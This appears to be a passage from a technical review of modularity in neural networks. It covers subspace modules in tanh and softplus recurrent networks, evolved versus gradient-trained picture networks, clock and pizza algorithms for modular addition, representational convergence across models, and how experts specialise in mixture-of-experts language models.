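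The retanh networks are a problem for this explanation. Their activity is never negative, so their neurons should specialise, but the 2019 group usually found only two clusters and suspected that the upper limit on activity was the reason. Driscoll and colleagues report that neurons did specialise in their non-negative networks. The two groups used different measures, and only Driscoll and colleagues penalised activity in all their main comparisons, so either difference could explain the conflicting results.

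The activation function can also affect what information a network keeps. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024) describes networks with one hidden layer that learned to sort four clusters of inputs into two classes. The hidden activity of tanh networks came to reflect the two classes, while that of ReLU networks preserved more of the differences between the four clusters. The representations in tanh and ReLU networks may therefore differ by more than a rotation.

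### Three levels of modularity

Driscoll and colleagues inferred the hidden clusters in tanh networks from patterns of activity. Saha and colleagues tested the idea by damaging combinations of neurons. They write the activations of a network's D neurons as a list h, and transform it into a new list of the same length,

z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res],

where Q is a D × D matrix. The block z_A should contain what task A needs, z_B what task B needs, and z_res everything else. The three stages of their search correspond to three levels of modularity. Q may only reorder the neurons at the *unit* level, and may rotate the axes at the *orthogonal* level. At the *linear* level the axes need not be at right angles, but there is a limit on how much more Q may stretch some directions than others.

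Each level includes the ones before it. To see why the last level can be necessary, suppose two neurons have activations h₁ = a + b and h₂ = b, and that task A reads a as h₁ − h₂ while task B reads b directly from h₂. The new axes z₁ = h₁ − h₂ and z₂ = h₂ separate the two quantities. No rotation can do this, because the two tasks read directions that are not at right angles.

To find Q, the researchers trained it so that a simple linear readout from z_A could perform task A, and a readout from z_B could perform task B. They then ran the whole network on 500 new trials of each task. At every time step, they transformed the activity, set one block to zero, transformed it back and let the network continue. Their score is

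(smaller of the two intended losses of accuracy) − (larger of the two unintended losses),

or zero if this is negative. An intended loss is the damage to a task from removing its own block, and an unintended loss is the damage from removing the other task's block.

In one experiment, ten tanh networks judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. They were right about 87% of the time on both. Removing the motion block lowered accuracy to 50.8% for motion and 83.6% for colour. Removing the colour block lowered it to 55.8% for colour and 84.6% for motion. Subtracting the larger unintended loss (3.6 points) from the smaller intended loss (31.4 points) gives a score of about 0.28. Because guessing is right half the time, complete loss of each ability with no other damage would score only about 0.37. The blocks existed only at the linear level, since reordering and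 rotation scored close to zero for every block size tested, from 2 to 50 dimensions.

The main comparison used networks of 256 neurons that had learned 11 of the earlier tasks, with at least 95% accuracy on each. Saha and colleagues chose Anti and DM1, in which the network reports the stronger of two stimuli, because these tasks share no computation. Specialised neurons, whose activity varied more than three times as much in one task as in the other, made up 74% of the softplus network but only 30% of the tanh network.

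| Level | Score with softplus | Score with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The unit scores come from sorting neurons by how specialised they were. Searching for a better way to sort the tanh neurons raised their score only to 0.08. The tanh network therefore had a double dissociation, but an inspector who disabled whole neurons would have missed it.

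The scores for softplus show that the search is imperfect. The linear level also allows any rotation, so its best score cannot be lower than the best orthogonal score, yet the search found 0.70 for linear and 0.73 for orthogonal. The search is also biased towards the more flexible levels, because it started each of them from the result of a stricter level and kept the version that seemed to separate the tasks best. This bias may exaggerate the gap between 0.37 and 0.47, but it is unlikely to explain the rise from almost nothing to 0.37.

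### Images and sentences

Saha and colleagues applied the same three levels to larger models, but mostly without damaging them. For vision, they repainted photographs in the styles of different paintings and trained Q to put images of the same scene close together in one block and images in the same style close together in the other. They then checked which other images lay nearest to each new image.

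In Swin-Base, an image-recognition transformer, the style block at the linear level retrieved images of the same style 16.1 times as often as the content block. The content block retrieved images of the same scene 5.3 times as often as the style block. With rotation alone, these ratios were 7.2 and 2.6, and with whole neurons they were close to 1, which means no separation. Most other families of vision model gave similar results. The main exception was the ResNets, an older family in which neither block retrieved style well.

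For language, one block had to bring together paraphrases, and the other had to bring together sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words. In GPT-2 XL, sorting whole neurons barely separated meaning from grammar. At the linear level, the meaning block's success at finding the closest grammatical match was 95% lower than the grammar block's. For paraphrases, the grammar block's success was 79% lower than the meaning block's, which is less surprising because paraphrases often share words.

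These retrieval tests show that the information can be separated, but not that the models use it separately. The difference matters in the motion and colour networks, where Saha and colleagues found one direction that predicted the strength of the motion signal fairly well and another that did the same for colour, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They suggest testing vision models directly by removing the content block and checking whether the model gets worse at recognising objects but can still judge textures.

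### Whether a flexible method finds modules anywhere

A sufficiently flexible transformation might find separate functions in any network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted transformation can match any algorithm to any neural network. In its experiments, the match was almost perfect even for networks with random weights, and it held on data not used to find the transformation. Success on new data is therefore not enough to answer the objection.

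Saha and colleagues restricted Q to linear maps, which rules out the most extreme cases, and ran several controls. If flexibility alone produced the separation, it should also have appeared between tasks that share their main computation, but it did not. They paired DM1 with a version that added a delay, and with another in which the network had to ignore some of the stimuli. Even with the most favourable settings, the scores were at most 0.05 with softplus and 0.002 with tanh.

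The researchers also trained new transformations for the motion and colour networks after shuffling the correct answers. The average score fell from 0.261 to 0.010. Random transformations with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009. In the vision model, shuffling the labels for content and style removed almost all the separation. The method also did not separate a digit image's content from the digit's category, which is the correct result because anything that identifies the content also identifies the category.

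These controls are good evidence that the double dissociations in the recurrent networks depend on how those networks work. They are weaker evidence about the vision and language models. Shuffled labels are a weak control for retrieval because they leave no consistent pattern to find. A stronger control would use the correct labels on untrained models, since random weights can preserve much of the input. The limit on stretching was also loose. In some settings for the vision model, Q stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another, which could turn a weak style signal into a large distance between images. However, the separation also appeared with much less stretching, and a weaker version appeared with rotations, which do not stretch anything.

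### Predicting the level as well as the modules

Suppose a researcher had predicted that a network trained on these tasks would have separate modules for Anti and DM1. For the tanh network, inspectors could judge the prediction wrong if they disabled groups of neurons, but right if they rotated the axes. To make the prediction testable, the researcher must specify which transformations inspectors may use and what score would refute it.

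Researchers know a network's activation function and training penalties before inspecting it, so they can also predict whether its modules will be made of whole neurons or subspaces. Activity that is non-negative and penalised favours modules made of whole neurons, although the retanh results leave some doubt. There is less reason to expect modules to line up with neurons without those conditions, as in a transformer's residual stream, where values can be negative and training does not usually penalise activity. A language model could therefore use overlapping sets of neurons for different kinds of reasoning and still have separate subspaces for them.

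A prediction would be even harder to satisfy by accident if it also specified the transformation in advance, as a theory can when it derives orthogonal subspaces from the training data. The inspector would then not need to search for a transformation, so the objection about flexibility would no longer apply.

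## Networks that behave alike but are built differently inside

A network's modules can be predicted from its task only if the task limits how a network can perform it, and some tasks barely do. For example, a chain of two neurons that multiplies its input by 6 can multiply by 2 and then by 3, or by 6 and then by 1, and no test of its behaviour will reveal which. Braun et al. (2025), in *Not All Solutions Are Created Equal*, analysed larger networks of this kind mathematically and found that two networks can compute the same function with different representations (the patterns of activity that encode each input), or different functions with similar representations. If other networks have as much freedom, knowing the task will not be enough to predict their modules.

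### Two networks that draw one skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's x and y coordinates, its distance from the centre and a constant, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture, so the picture shows everything the network does. Each hidden neuron also has an activation at every pixel, so researchers can draw its activations as a picture too.

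Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the program randomly changed the networks that generated them to produce the next generation. Visitors could continue from each other's images, often with no particular picture in mind, and one line of descent produced an image of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved skull network into an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then gave a second network the same architecture and random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two networks' final pictures look identical. In the evolved network, most neurons' pictures are symmetric from an early layer, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears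 only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns.

A network can make an image symmetric by using a neuron that computes 2e^(−x²) − 1, where x is the horizontal position. This function, one of those available in Picbreeder, has the same value at x and −x. If later neurons receive the horizontal position only through that neuron, the left and right sides of the image will match, whatever the later neurons' weights. Another network can draw the same image by fitting each side separately, but then a change to one side need not affect the other.

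Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In an evolved apple, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. In the trained skull, changing any weight only distorted the picture. The researchers chose which examples to print but also published all the others.

They call the trained network's representation *fractured* because it stores the same information in several unconnected places, such as once for each side of the skull. They call it *entangled* because features that should vary independently change together. In the trained apple network, for example, weights that changed the apple's size also changed its stem. Fracture resembles the duplicate adders that Csordás and colleagues found, and entanglement is a lack of functional modularity.

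The trained network might still have modules along directions that do not line up with its neurons, as the tanh networks in the previous section did. Kumar and colleagues checked this by rotating each layer's activity to its main directions of variation, which made the patterns only slightly more orderly. They also changed groups of weights along random directions, which again distorted the trained skull but produced meaningful changes in the evolved one. This is reasonable evidence against hidden modules, but a random direction will rarely line up with a module. Training the transformation to separate two functions, as Saha and colleagues did, would be a stronger test.

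The two skulls show that neither a network's behaviour nor its architecture determines its internal structure. However, the two networks had very different histories. Picbreeder's visitors kept changing their goals while preserving useful features, and symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before any of them looked like a skull. Similarly, Kashtan and Alon's networks developed modules when their goals changed but shared sub-problems. Picbreeder's visitors also chose among randomly altered images, so networks that changed in orderly ways probably left more descendants.

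Evolution alone does not explain the result. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that used Picbreeder's algorithm to evolve networks towards fixed target images. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), which replaces Picbreeder's visitors with AI agents, also notes that evolution towards a single target fails even for images that people have already evolved. A researcher who knew how each skull network came about would therefore have had some reason to expect the difference.

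### When gradient descent finds a tidier structure

Later experiments suggest that gradient descent can produce more orderly picture networks under the right conditions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed neurons that behaved like others in the same layer and retrained the rest. In one case, this reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric patterns. Pruning to the same size with three standard methods did not have this effect.

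The score is the share of weights that can be changed slightly without stopping an image-recognition model from identifying the object. It peaked at a particular number of layers, which differed between pictures, and fell quickly on either side. The best depth could be estimated from how well the picture compressed as a file, so the conditions for orderly structure could be predicted in advance. But the estimate allows an error of six layers, and the score could collapse within three. The score is also an imperfect measure of modularity, because a weight that does almost nothing counts toward it.

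Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training objective instead. They trained a second network alongside the main one, to compress the main network's activity into a few numbers and reconstruct it. At each training step, they first adjusted the main network to reduce

(error on the task) + λ × (error in reconstructing its activity),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They then updated the second network, using only the activity that it already reconstructed best, so that it would not adapt to irregular patterns. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the penalty favours them. Some networks trained this way to draw a butterfly had many more symmetric neurons, although the result depended on the random starting weights.

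The penalty also helped a small transformer learn division modulo 97. Adding the most effective version of the penalty to weight decay cut the median number of training steps needed to reach 99% accuracy on problems outside the training set from 98,000 to 8,000. This is good evidence that the penalty helps networks find general solutions, but a network can have regular activity without being modular. One of the butterfly networks had many near-identical neurons, so its activity was regular even though it didn't divide the task among different parts.

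A more direct way to divide the work is to make groups of neurons compete. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) split a layer into groups and kept only the most active group on for each image. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs, used the same group about three times as often as expected by chance, although the rule for choosing groups did not use the labels.

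### Whether large models are fractured

Kumar and colleagues say that large models might be fractured and that this needs study. They note that transformers differ from their picture networks in ways that might help or hurt, and that more data might unify what a small dataset leaves fractured. Do and colleagues found that training one network to draw three pictures destroyed the orderly structure, but three unrelated pictures are a poor substitute for many examples of one kind of thing.

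The evidence from language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three attempts, but always gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. Kumar and colleagues infer that it used different procedures for different objects. GPT-4 answered correctly, but they point out that it might have learned either one general procedure or many separate ones that together covered more cases. GPT-3's mistake is also inconclusive, because a single adder would fail on animals too if an earlier step passed it the wrong numbers.

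Sheppard and colleagues find evidence of both unified and fractured representations in newer models. Language models represent days of the week and colours in simple geometric patterns, but rewording a prompt without changing its meaning made GPT-5 18.3% worse at following instructions. They suggest that models may have unified representations of topics with plenty of training data and fractured ones of rarer topics. An investigator could test this by measuring how much data covers each topic before inspecting the model.

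Such an inspection would have to include interventions. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fracture as a case in which two representations are equivalent on ordinary data but respond differently to interventions. Comparing the outputs of the two skull networks would not have revealed that they differ inside.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition is addition that wraps round, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Small networks can learn it perfectly, and researchers have worked out in detail how they do so. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) sets out two methods that Zhong and colleagues described in 2023, the clock and the pizza. Both place each number a on a circle, at the angle

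360° × f × a / n,

where n is the number of hours and f is a whole number called the frequency.

With n = 12 and f = 1, the number 9 lies at 270° and 5 at 150°. Their coordinates (cosine, then sine) are (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5). The clock method adds the angles A and B using the standard formulas

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B,
sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.

These give (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from this point. The right answer scores 1, but 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock both score 0.87, so a small error could change the result. Repeating the calculation with f = 5 and adding the scores gives 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other.

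The pizza method adds the coordinates instead of the angles. For 9 and 5, the sum is (−0.87, −0.5), which points to 7 o'clock, halfway between them. The table compares the two methods for four pairs of numbers whose answer is 2.

| Numbers | Clock: direction | Clock: length | Pizza: direction | Pizza: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 5 | 2 o'clock | 1 | 7 o'clock | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 o'clock | 1 | 1 o'clock | 2 |
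| 11 and 3 | 2 o'clock | 1 | 1 o'clock | 1 |
| 10 and 4 | 2 o'clock | 1 | None | 0 |

All the pizza results lie on one line through the centre, from 1 o'clock to 7 o'clock. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer if a later step treats both ends alike. But numbers on opposite sides of the circle cancel out, as 10 and 4 do. Experimenters usually choose a prime n, which rules out exact cancellation. Two numbers can still nearly cancel, so the network needs other frequencies at which they are not nearly opposite.

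These differences let researchers tell the methods apart. Only the pizza signal's strength depends on the distance between the two numbers. The pizza output also responds identically to small changes in either number's coordinates, because the method uses just the sum of those coordinates.

A network's architecture influences which method it learns. The clock method requires multiplying one number's coordinates by the other's, which attention can do because its strength depends on the input. Zhong and colleagues found that transformers with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock, while those with constant attention learned the pizza. Small changes in the settings or starting weights could also change the method, and some networks used both in parallel. Someone would have needed to know the type of attention as well as the task to have a good chance of predicting the method.

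### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. According to the theorem, a number can be identified by its remainders. For example, 11 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4.

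In a pizza network with n = 59, one group of neurons had a frequency of 15. Its activity peaked at intervals of 59/15 ≈ 3.93, so a neuron that responded strongly to a number also responded strongly to the numbers four above and four below. The group therefore roughly tracked the remainder after division by 4. A group with another frequency narrows the answer to numbers with a different spacing, and the correct answer is the one that fits all the groups. The clock network showed the same pattern.

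The two networks combine the coordinates differently, but both narrow down the answer with a separate group of neurons for each frequency. A prediction that modules divide by frequency would therefore hold for both networks, even if a prediction about the operation inside each module could fail for one of them.

Chughtai and colleagues (2023) tested how much networks trained on the same task have in common, using modular addition and other operations with a similar mathematical structure. Group theory provides a list of the features that could solve each task, and they found that networks consistently used features from this list. Which features a particular network used, and the order in which it learned them, were arbitrary. For addition modulo 59, there are 29 essentially different frequencies, so a researcher could list the candidates beforehand but not predict which ones a given network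 would use.

The waves do not depend on gradient descent either. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes a different training algorithm that also produced wave-shaped weights for modular addition. Modular addition restricts its solutions much more than drawing a skull does. But a language model that learns arithmetic from text may not use such a clean method. Kumar and colleagues cite work showing that one version of Claude added 36 and 59 partly by using a rule about the answer's approximate size.

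### Models that converge

The main evidence against unlimited variety in networks' internal structure comes from comparing large models. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models become more alike inside as they improve, even if one learns from images and another from text, because they approach the same statistical model of the world. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that the original test of the hypothesis measured whether two models place similar items close together.

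One measure of how similar two models' representations are uses photographs with captions. For a photograph of a beach, a researcher lists the ten photographs whose representations in a vision model are closest to it, then the ten captions whose representations in a language model are closest to the beach's caption. If four of the ten photographs have their captions on the second list, the score is 0.4. The researcher repeats this for every photograph and averages the scores.

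Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that wider or deeper networks can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. When they corrected for this by comparing the real scores with scores for randomly matched items, most of the apparent convergence in measures of overall structure disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend with scale also remained in three neighbour-based measures and largely disappeared in three global ones.

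The surviving trend seems to extend to newer models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that more capable language models still align better with vision models if the captions are clean and informative. However, this alignment is much weaker than the alignment between two models of the same kind.

Researchers agree less about the cause. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes disagreement about what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that some of the alignment may come from spurious correlations rather than a shared reality. Random matching can rule out agreement by chance, but not a bias that the photographs and captions share. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) adds that the training procedure and objective determine which similarity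 tests separately trained models reliably pass.

### Similar representations without similar parts

Two models could converge perfectly in this way and still have different modules. If a network's activity is rotated so that two neurons holding a and b instead hold (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, the distance between its responses to any two inputs stays the same. The two versions will therefore score as identical on a measure based on neighbours or distances, although only the first has a separate neuron for each quantity.

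Networks that are similar at one layer may also differ in what they compute next. Two networks could represent four numbers identically, and then one could use a single adder for both sums while the other used two. Ablation is a more direct test, so Han and colleagues' finding of separate domains in six language models is better evidence about modules than a similarity score would be. Yamins and Nayebi's theorem does match individual neurons, but only in networks with no more neurons than they need.

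A low similarity score can also be misleading. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes networks that had to compute several features with matched roles. How the networks represented a feature depended on factors such as its complexity and when they learned it. Two networks could therefore divide their work in the same way and still receive a low similarity score.

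Some pressures reduce this freedom. Braun et al. found that a network must use a task-specific representation if it has to resist noise in its weights, but not if it only has to resist noise in its inputs or generalise well. In the chain that multiplies by 6, small random errors in the two weights produce an output error with variance proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This sum is 37 for weights of 6 and 1, 13 for 2 and 3, and 12, the lowest possible, when both weights are √6. A researcher who knew that the network had to tolerate such noise could predict the weights, apart from their signs. Weight decay also favours the smallest sum of squares, but it produced no modules in Qian and colleagues' experiments. A pressure can therefore determine how a network represents something without dividing the network into modules.

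## Networks with built-in compartments

Designers can divide a network into compartments before training starts and limit the links between them. Many of the largest language models already have such compartments, known as experts. If each compartment took on a distinct part of the task, anyone with the design documents could predict where the functional modules would be. But the design only fixes where the compartments are, and whether each one takes on its intended function depends on the task and the training.

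### Two halves and two digits

The two-part network that Béna and Goodman built is a good place to start, because its task has an obvious division: one digit for each half, with a single bit (odd or even) to send to the other. If p is the fraction of the possible links between the halves that exist, then

Q = ½ × (1 − p) / (1 + p).

With 100 neurons in each half, there are 10,000 possible links in each direction. At a Q of 0.35, which produced little or no specialisation, about 1,800 links remain each way to carry one bit. At 0.49, where two of the three measures of specialisation began to rise, only about 100 remain each way.

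Each measure compares how strongly a half is tied to its own digit and to the other digit. For the retraining measure, Béna and Goodman passed each half's activity through a bottleneck of five neurons, which could carry a digit's identity but not much of the image. For another, they searched for the 5% of the network's weights that best recognised one digit and counted how many lay in each half. The third was the correlation between a half's activity on two inputs that shared only one digit.

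In later experiments on networks with 25 neurons in each half, Béna and Goodman used ablation instead of the search for weights and scaled every measure from 0 to 1. For example, the score would be 0.6 if a new output step could identify each half's own digit perfectly and the other digit only 40% as well, after correcting for chance. Specialisation was again weak even above Q = 0.4.

Specialisation also depended on the task. The halves specialised less when the two digits were often the same, because recognising one then revealed much about the other. They specialised more when each half received letters from a different set, and when neurons or links were scarce. When both halves could see both digits, specialisation fell considerably, and the halves divided the work only if neither had enough neurons to recognise both digits.

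Sometimes the halves divided the work in a way nobody had intended. In one design, each half gave its own answer and the network used the more confident one. Often, one half came to make all the decisions, so it had to recognise both digits, while the other supplied supporting information. Béna and Goodman point out that this is arguably a form of specialisation, although it scores as a lack of specialisation on their measures.

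Specialisation also changed while a network was processing a single input. In densely linked networks, it collapsed as soon as the halves began to communicate. If only one digit had appeared so far, both halves specialised in that digit. A prediction about these halves would therefore have to specify a time as well as a function. An investigator could know the number of neurons, the links and the inputs beforehand. The size of each effect depended on the exact architecture, though, so the results help predict the direction of the effects but not their exact size.

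### How a mixture of experts works

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the MLP in a transformer layer with many smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router. For each token, the router gives every expert a score and converts the scores to probabilities that add up to 1. Only the experts with the highest probabilities run, and the layer's output is

output = sum over the chosen experts of (routing probability) × (expert's output).

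Suppose a layer has four experts and runs two of them for each token. If the router gives the experts scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, these become probabilities of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. The layer then adds 0.64 times the first expert's output to 0.24 times the second's, and skips the other two. The next layer repeats this with its own router and experts. Skipping experts means a large model needs less computation to run. For example, Cohere's Command A+ model has 218 billion parameters but uses only 25 billion for each token.

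Training adjusts the router and the experts together to reduce the error in predicting text. The router could end up sending nearly everything to a few experts, so developers add a penalty:

(number of experts) × sum over experts of (share of tokens received) × (average routing probability).

With four experts, this equals 1 if the router spreads the work evenly and 4 if it sends everything to one expert with certainty. The penalty pushes the router toward using every expert, but not toward sending mathematics to one and poetry to another. In most MoE models, the experts also share the attention heads and the residual stream, so they are far from isolated.

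### What experts do after ordinary training

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, grouped tokens from 12,000 documents by how a standard mixture-of-experts (MoE) model routed them. A prediction of one expert per subject would have been wrong for this model, because the groups were mostly grammatical, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, and the tokens of a single document were scattered across many groups.

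Other researchers have reported experts for broad subjects. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that both descriptions are incomplete. They had one language model label hundreds of experts from example texts and another check the labels on new texts. They found that experts often perform a narrow operation, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. Such an expert works within one subject but does not represent the whole subject.

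Herbst and colleagues also found that a single neuron in an expert was usually better at identifying a concept than a single neuron in an ordinary model, especially in models that run a small share of their experts. Part of this advantage may come from the test, which picked the best expert for each concept and used only the tokens that the router sent to that expert.

Neurons in these models specialise by subject, but those that specialise in the same subject are spread across experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored every neuron in six models by how much it contributed to its layer's output on texts about medicine, code and other subjects. They selected the top 6.25% for each subject. The selections from two samples of text overlapped by 58 to 74% when the samples were on the same subject, compared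 with 15 to 24% when they were on different subjects and about 6% by chance.

The neurons for one subject were spread unevenly over several experts, which also contained neurons for other subjects. Between 13 and 23% of the experts held 66 to 83% of the neurons selected for that subject alone, and the router favoured those experts on that subject. Examining only whole experts could therefore miss much of the division, just as disabling single neurons would have missed the modules in the tanh networks. Switching between multiple-choice questions and free text on the same subject reduced the overlap between the selected neurons to about 35%, so neurons that seem to be for medicine may partly be for multiple-choice questions.

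#### Removing families of experts

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested functional modularity by disabling experts in Command A+. They identified the 16 experts (out of 128) that the router most favoured for each of six areas, and recorded their hypotheses before disabling any. They counted a group of 16 as a module if removing it harmed its own area more than removing random experts did, and at least three times as much as it harmed any related area.

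The table gives damage as the rise in prediction error. A rise of 1.80 means the probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about six. The last column is the largest damage elsewhere divided by the damage to the family's own area, so a module needs a ratio of at most 0.33.

| Family | Damage to its own area | Limit for random experts | Largest damage elsewhere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
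| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.24 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.33 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.22 |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.35 |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | – |

Arabic, Spanish and mathematics met the criterion, but only Arabic still met it after Salomone and colleagues allowed for sampling error. The result for mathematics also changed when they counted correct answers instead. Removing the mathematics experts lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points in mathematics and 11 in general reasoning, although the tests had only 25 and 80 questions respectively.

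Armstrong and colleagues suggest that separate neurons form where the training data already use different tokens. Arabic fits this suggestion because it has its own script. Chinese also has its own script but had the worst ratio in the table, so the suggestion cannot be the whole explanation.

The test may also understate how modular the model is. Salomone and colleagues appear to have disabled the experts with the same 16 numbers in every layer, but the numbering is arbitrary, so expert 30 in one layer may have nothing in common with expert 30 in the next. Choosing a separate family in each layer might have produced cleaner divisions.

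### Grouping experts by document

Wang and colleagues wanted experts to divide by subject, so that someone who needs a model only for mathematics could load only its mathematics experts. Because a document usually stays on one subject, they could encourage this division without labeling subjects, by restricting all the tokens in a document to the same pool of experts.

The program chooses the pool by averaging the routing probabilities over the document and keeping the experts with the highest averages. Suppose a layer has four experts and runs one per token, and a document has two tokens. The probabilities are 50%, 10%, 30% and 10% for the first token, and 10%, 5%, 40% and 45% for the second. The averages are 30%, 7.5%, 35% and 27.5%, so a pool of two contains experts 1 and 3. The second token goes to expert 3, although a standard model would have sent it to expert 4.

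The usual penalty for using experts unevenly conflicts with this rule. Developers often calculate it over a few documents at a time, which pushes each document's tokens to spread across all the experts. Wang and colleagues calculated it over many more documents, so that each document could keep to its own pool while different documents used different experts. They also varied the pool size at random, because models trained with one size worked poorly with others.

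They trained their model, EMO, and a standard MoE model on the same trillion tokens. Both had 128 experts per layer and ran eight for each token. The researchers then kept only the experts most relevant to each subject and deleted the rest. On tests covering subjects such as mathematics, physics and history, accuracy fell by these amounts:

| Experts kept | EMO | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
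| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

The standard model answered only 42.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, the main multiple-choice test, where guessing gives 25%. A loss of 15 points therefore removes nearly all of its advantage over guessing.

The groups of tokens in EMO also differed, corresponding to subjects such as health, news reporting, and US politics and elections. Tokens from one document mostly fell into the same group, but the training rule directly encourages this, so it is weak evidence that the experts had specialised by subject. The fact that separate documents about health used the same experts is better evidence, because the rule did not require it.

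The rule predicts that experts will divide by features that stay constant within a document and differ between documents. Groups of experts for prepositions or articles would have been evidence against it. It does not predict which subjects will get their own experts, or which of the 128 experts will handle mathematics. Wang and colleagues had to find this out by running examples through the model, although a single test question preceded by a few worked examples was enough.

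Keeping only a few experts shows that they are nearly sufficient for the model to handle a subject, but not that the model needs them. This difference matters for one use that Wang and colleagues propose, switching off experts in dangerous areas of biomedicine. Supporting that use would require removing the biomedical experts and showing that the model loses that knowledge and little else.

### Experts modelled on brain networks

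AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) chose the compartments themselves in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*. They took existing language models with up to 3 billion parameters and made four copies of every layer, called experts, each corresponding to a different brain network. The language expert corresponds to the brain's language network, and the logic expert to a network that becomes more active during difficult problems. The social expert corresponds to areas for reasoning about other people's thoughts, and the world expert to a network involved in memory and imagination.

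Training had three stages. AlKhamissi and colleagues first collected 3,055 examples of step-by-step reasoning, had GPT-4o assign each sentence to one of the experts, and trained each expert only on its assigned sentences. Next, they froze the experts and trained the router on the same examples. Finally, they trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples without labels. The experts largely kept their roles in this last stage, even though nothing in it required them to.

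Removing the logic expert greatly reduced performance on mathematics problems, while removing the social expert slightly improved it. Removing the language expert seriously reduced performance on every test. Most tokens passed through that expert in the early layers, so this result is weak evidence about whether language is separate from reasoning. The language expert's early role is one of the few features of these models that emerged without being designed.

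The researchers also applied tests that neuroscientists use to locate brain networks. The test for difficult problems correctly identified the logic expert. The language test identified the language expert in early layers but the world expert in later ones. The social test was less successful, perhaps because it had only ten pairs of examples.

These results show that a small amount of labelled data can determine what each compartment does, but they are weak evidence that the brain's divisions are the right ones for a language model. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared their models with versions that had no planned specialisation, not with versions trained on a different set of four categories. They expect the method to work for other divisions, such as technical subjects or languages. The type of compartment also mattered, because clear specialisation did not appear at some model sizes when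 the experts shared their attention heads, as they do in most MoE models.

### Competition between groups of neurons

Rossigneux and Haroun, whose networks keep only the most active group of neurons in a layer on for each image, used neither labels nor a separate router to choose the group. Without further pressure, one group could win every time, since winning brings more training, which makes it more likely to win again. They therefore added two terms to the training objective:

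(average uncertainty about the group for one image) − (uncertainty about the group across all images).

Uncertainty here means entropy, which is 0 when one group is certain and log 2 ≈ 0.69 when two groups are equally likely. With two images and two groups, the sum is 0 if both images are certain to use the same group or if both groups are equally likely for each image. It reaches its minimum of −0.69 only when the two images are certain to use different groups.

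In a network with four groups, knowing which group an image used gave 0.65 of a possible 1.39 units of information about its class. The figure was 0.04 for an ordinary network and 0.05 for one trained with a penalty that separates clusters of weights. The objective does not use classes, so the divisions between groups came from the images and the recognition task. Of the pairs of classes that shared a group in the four-group network, 28% also shared one in a separately trained eight-group network, compared with the 14% expected by chance.

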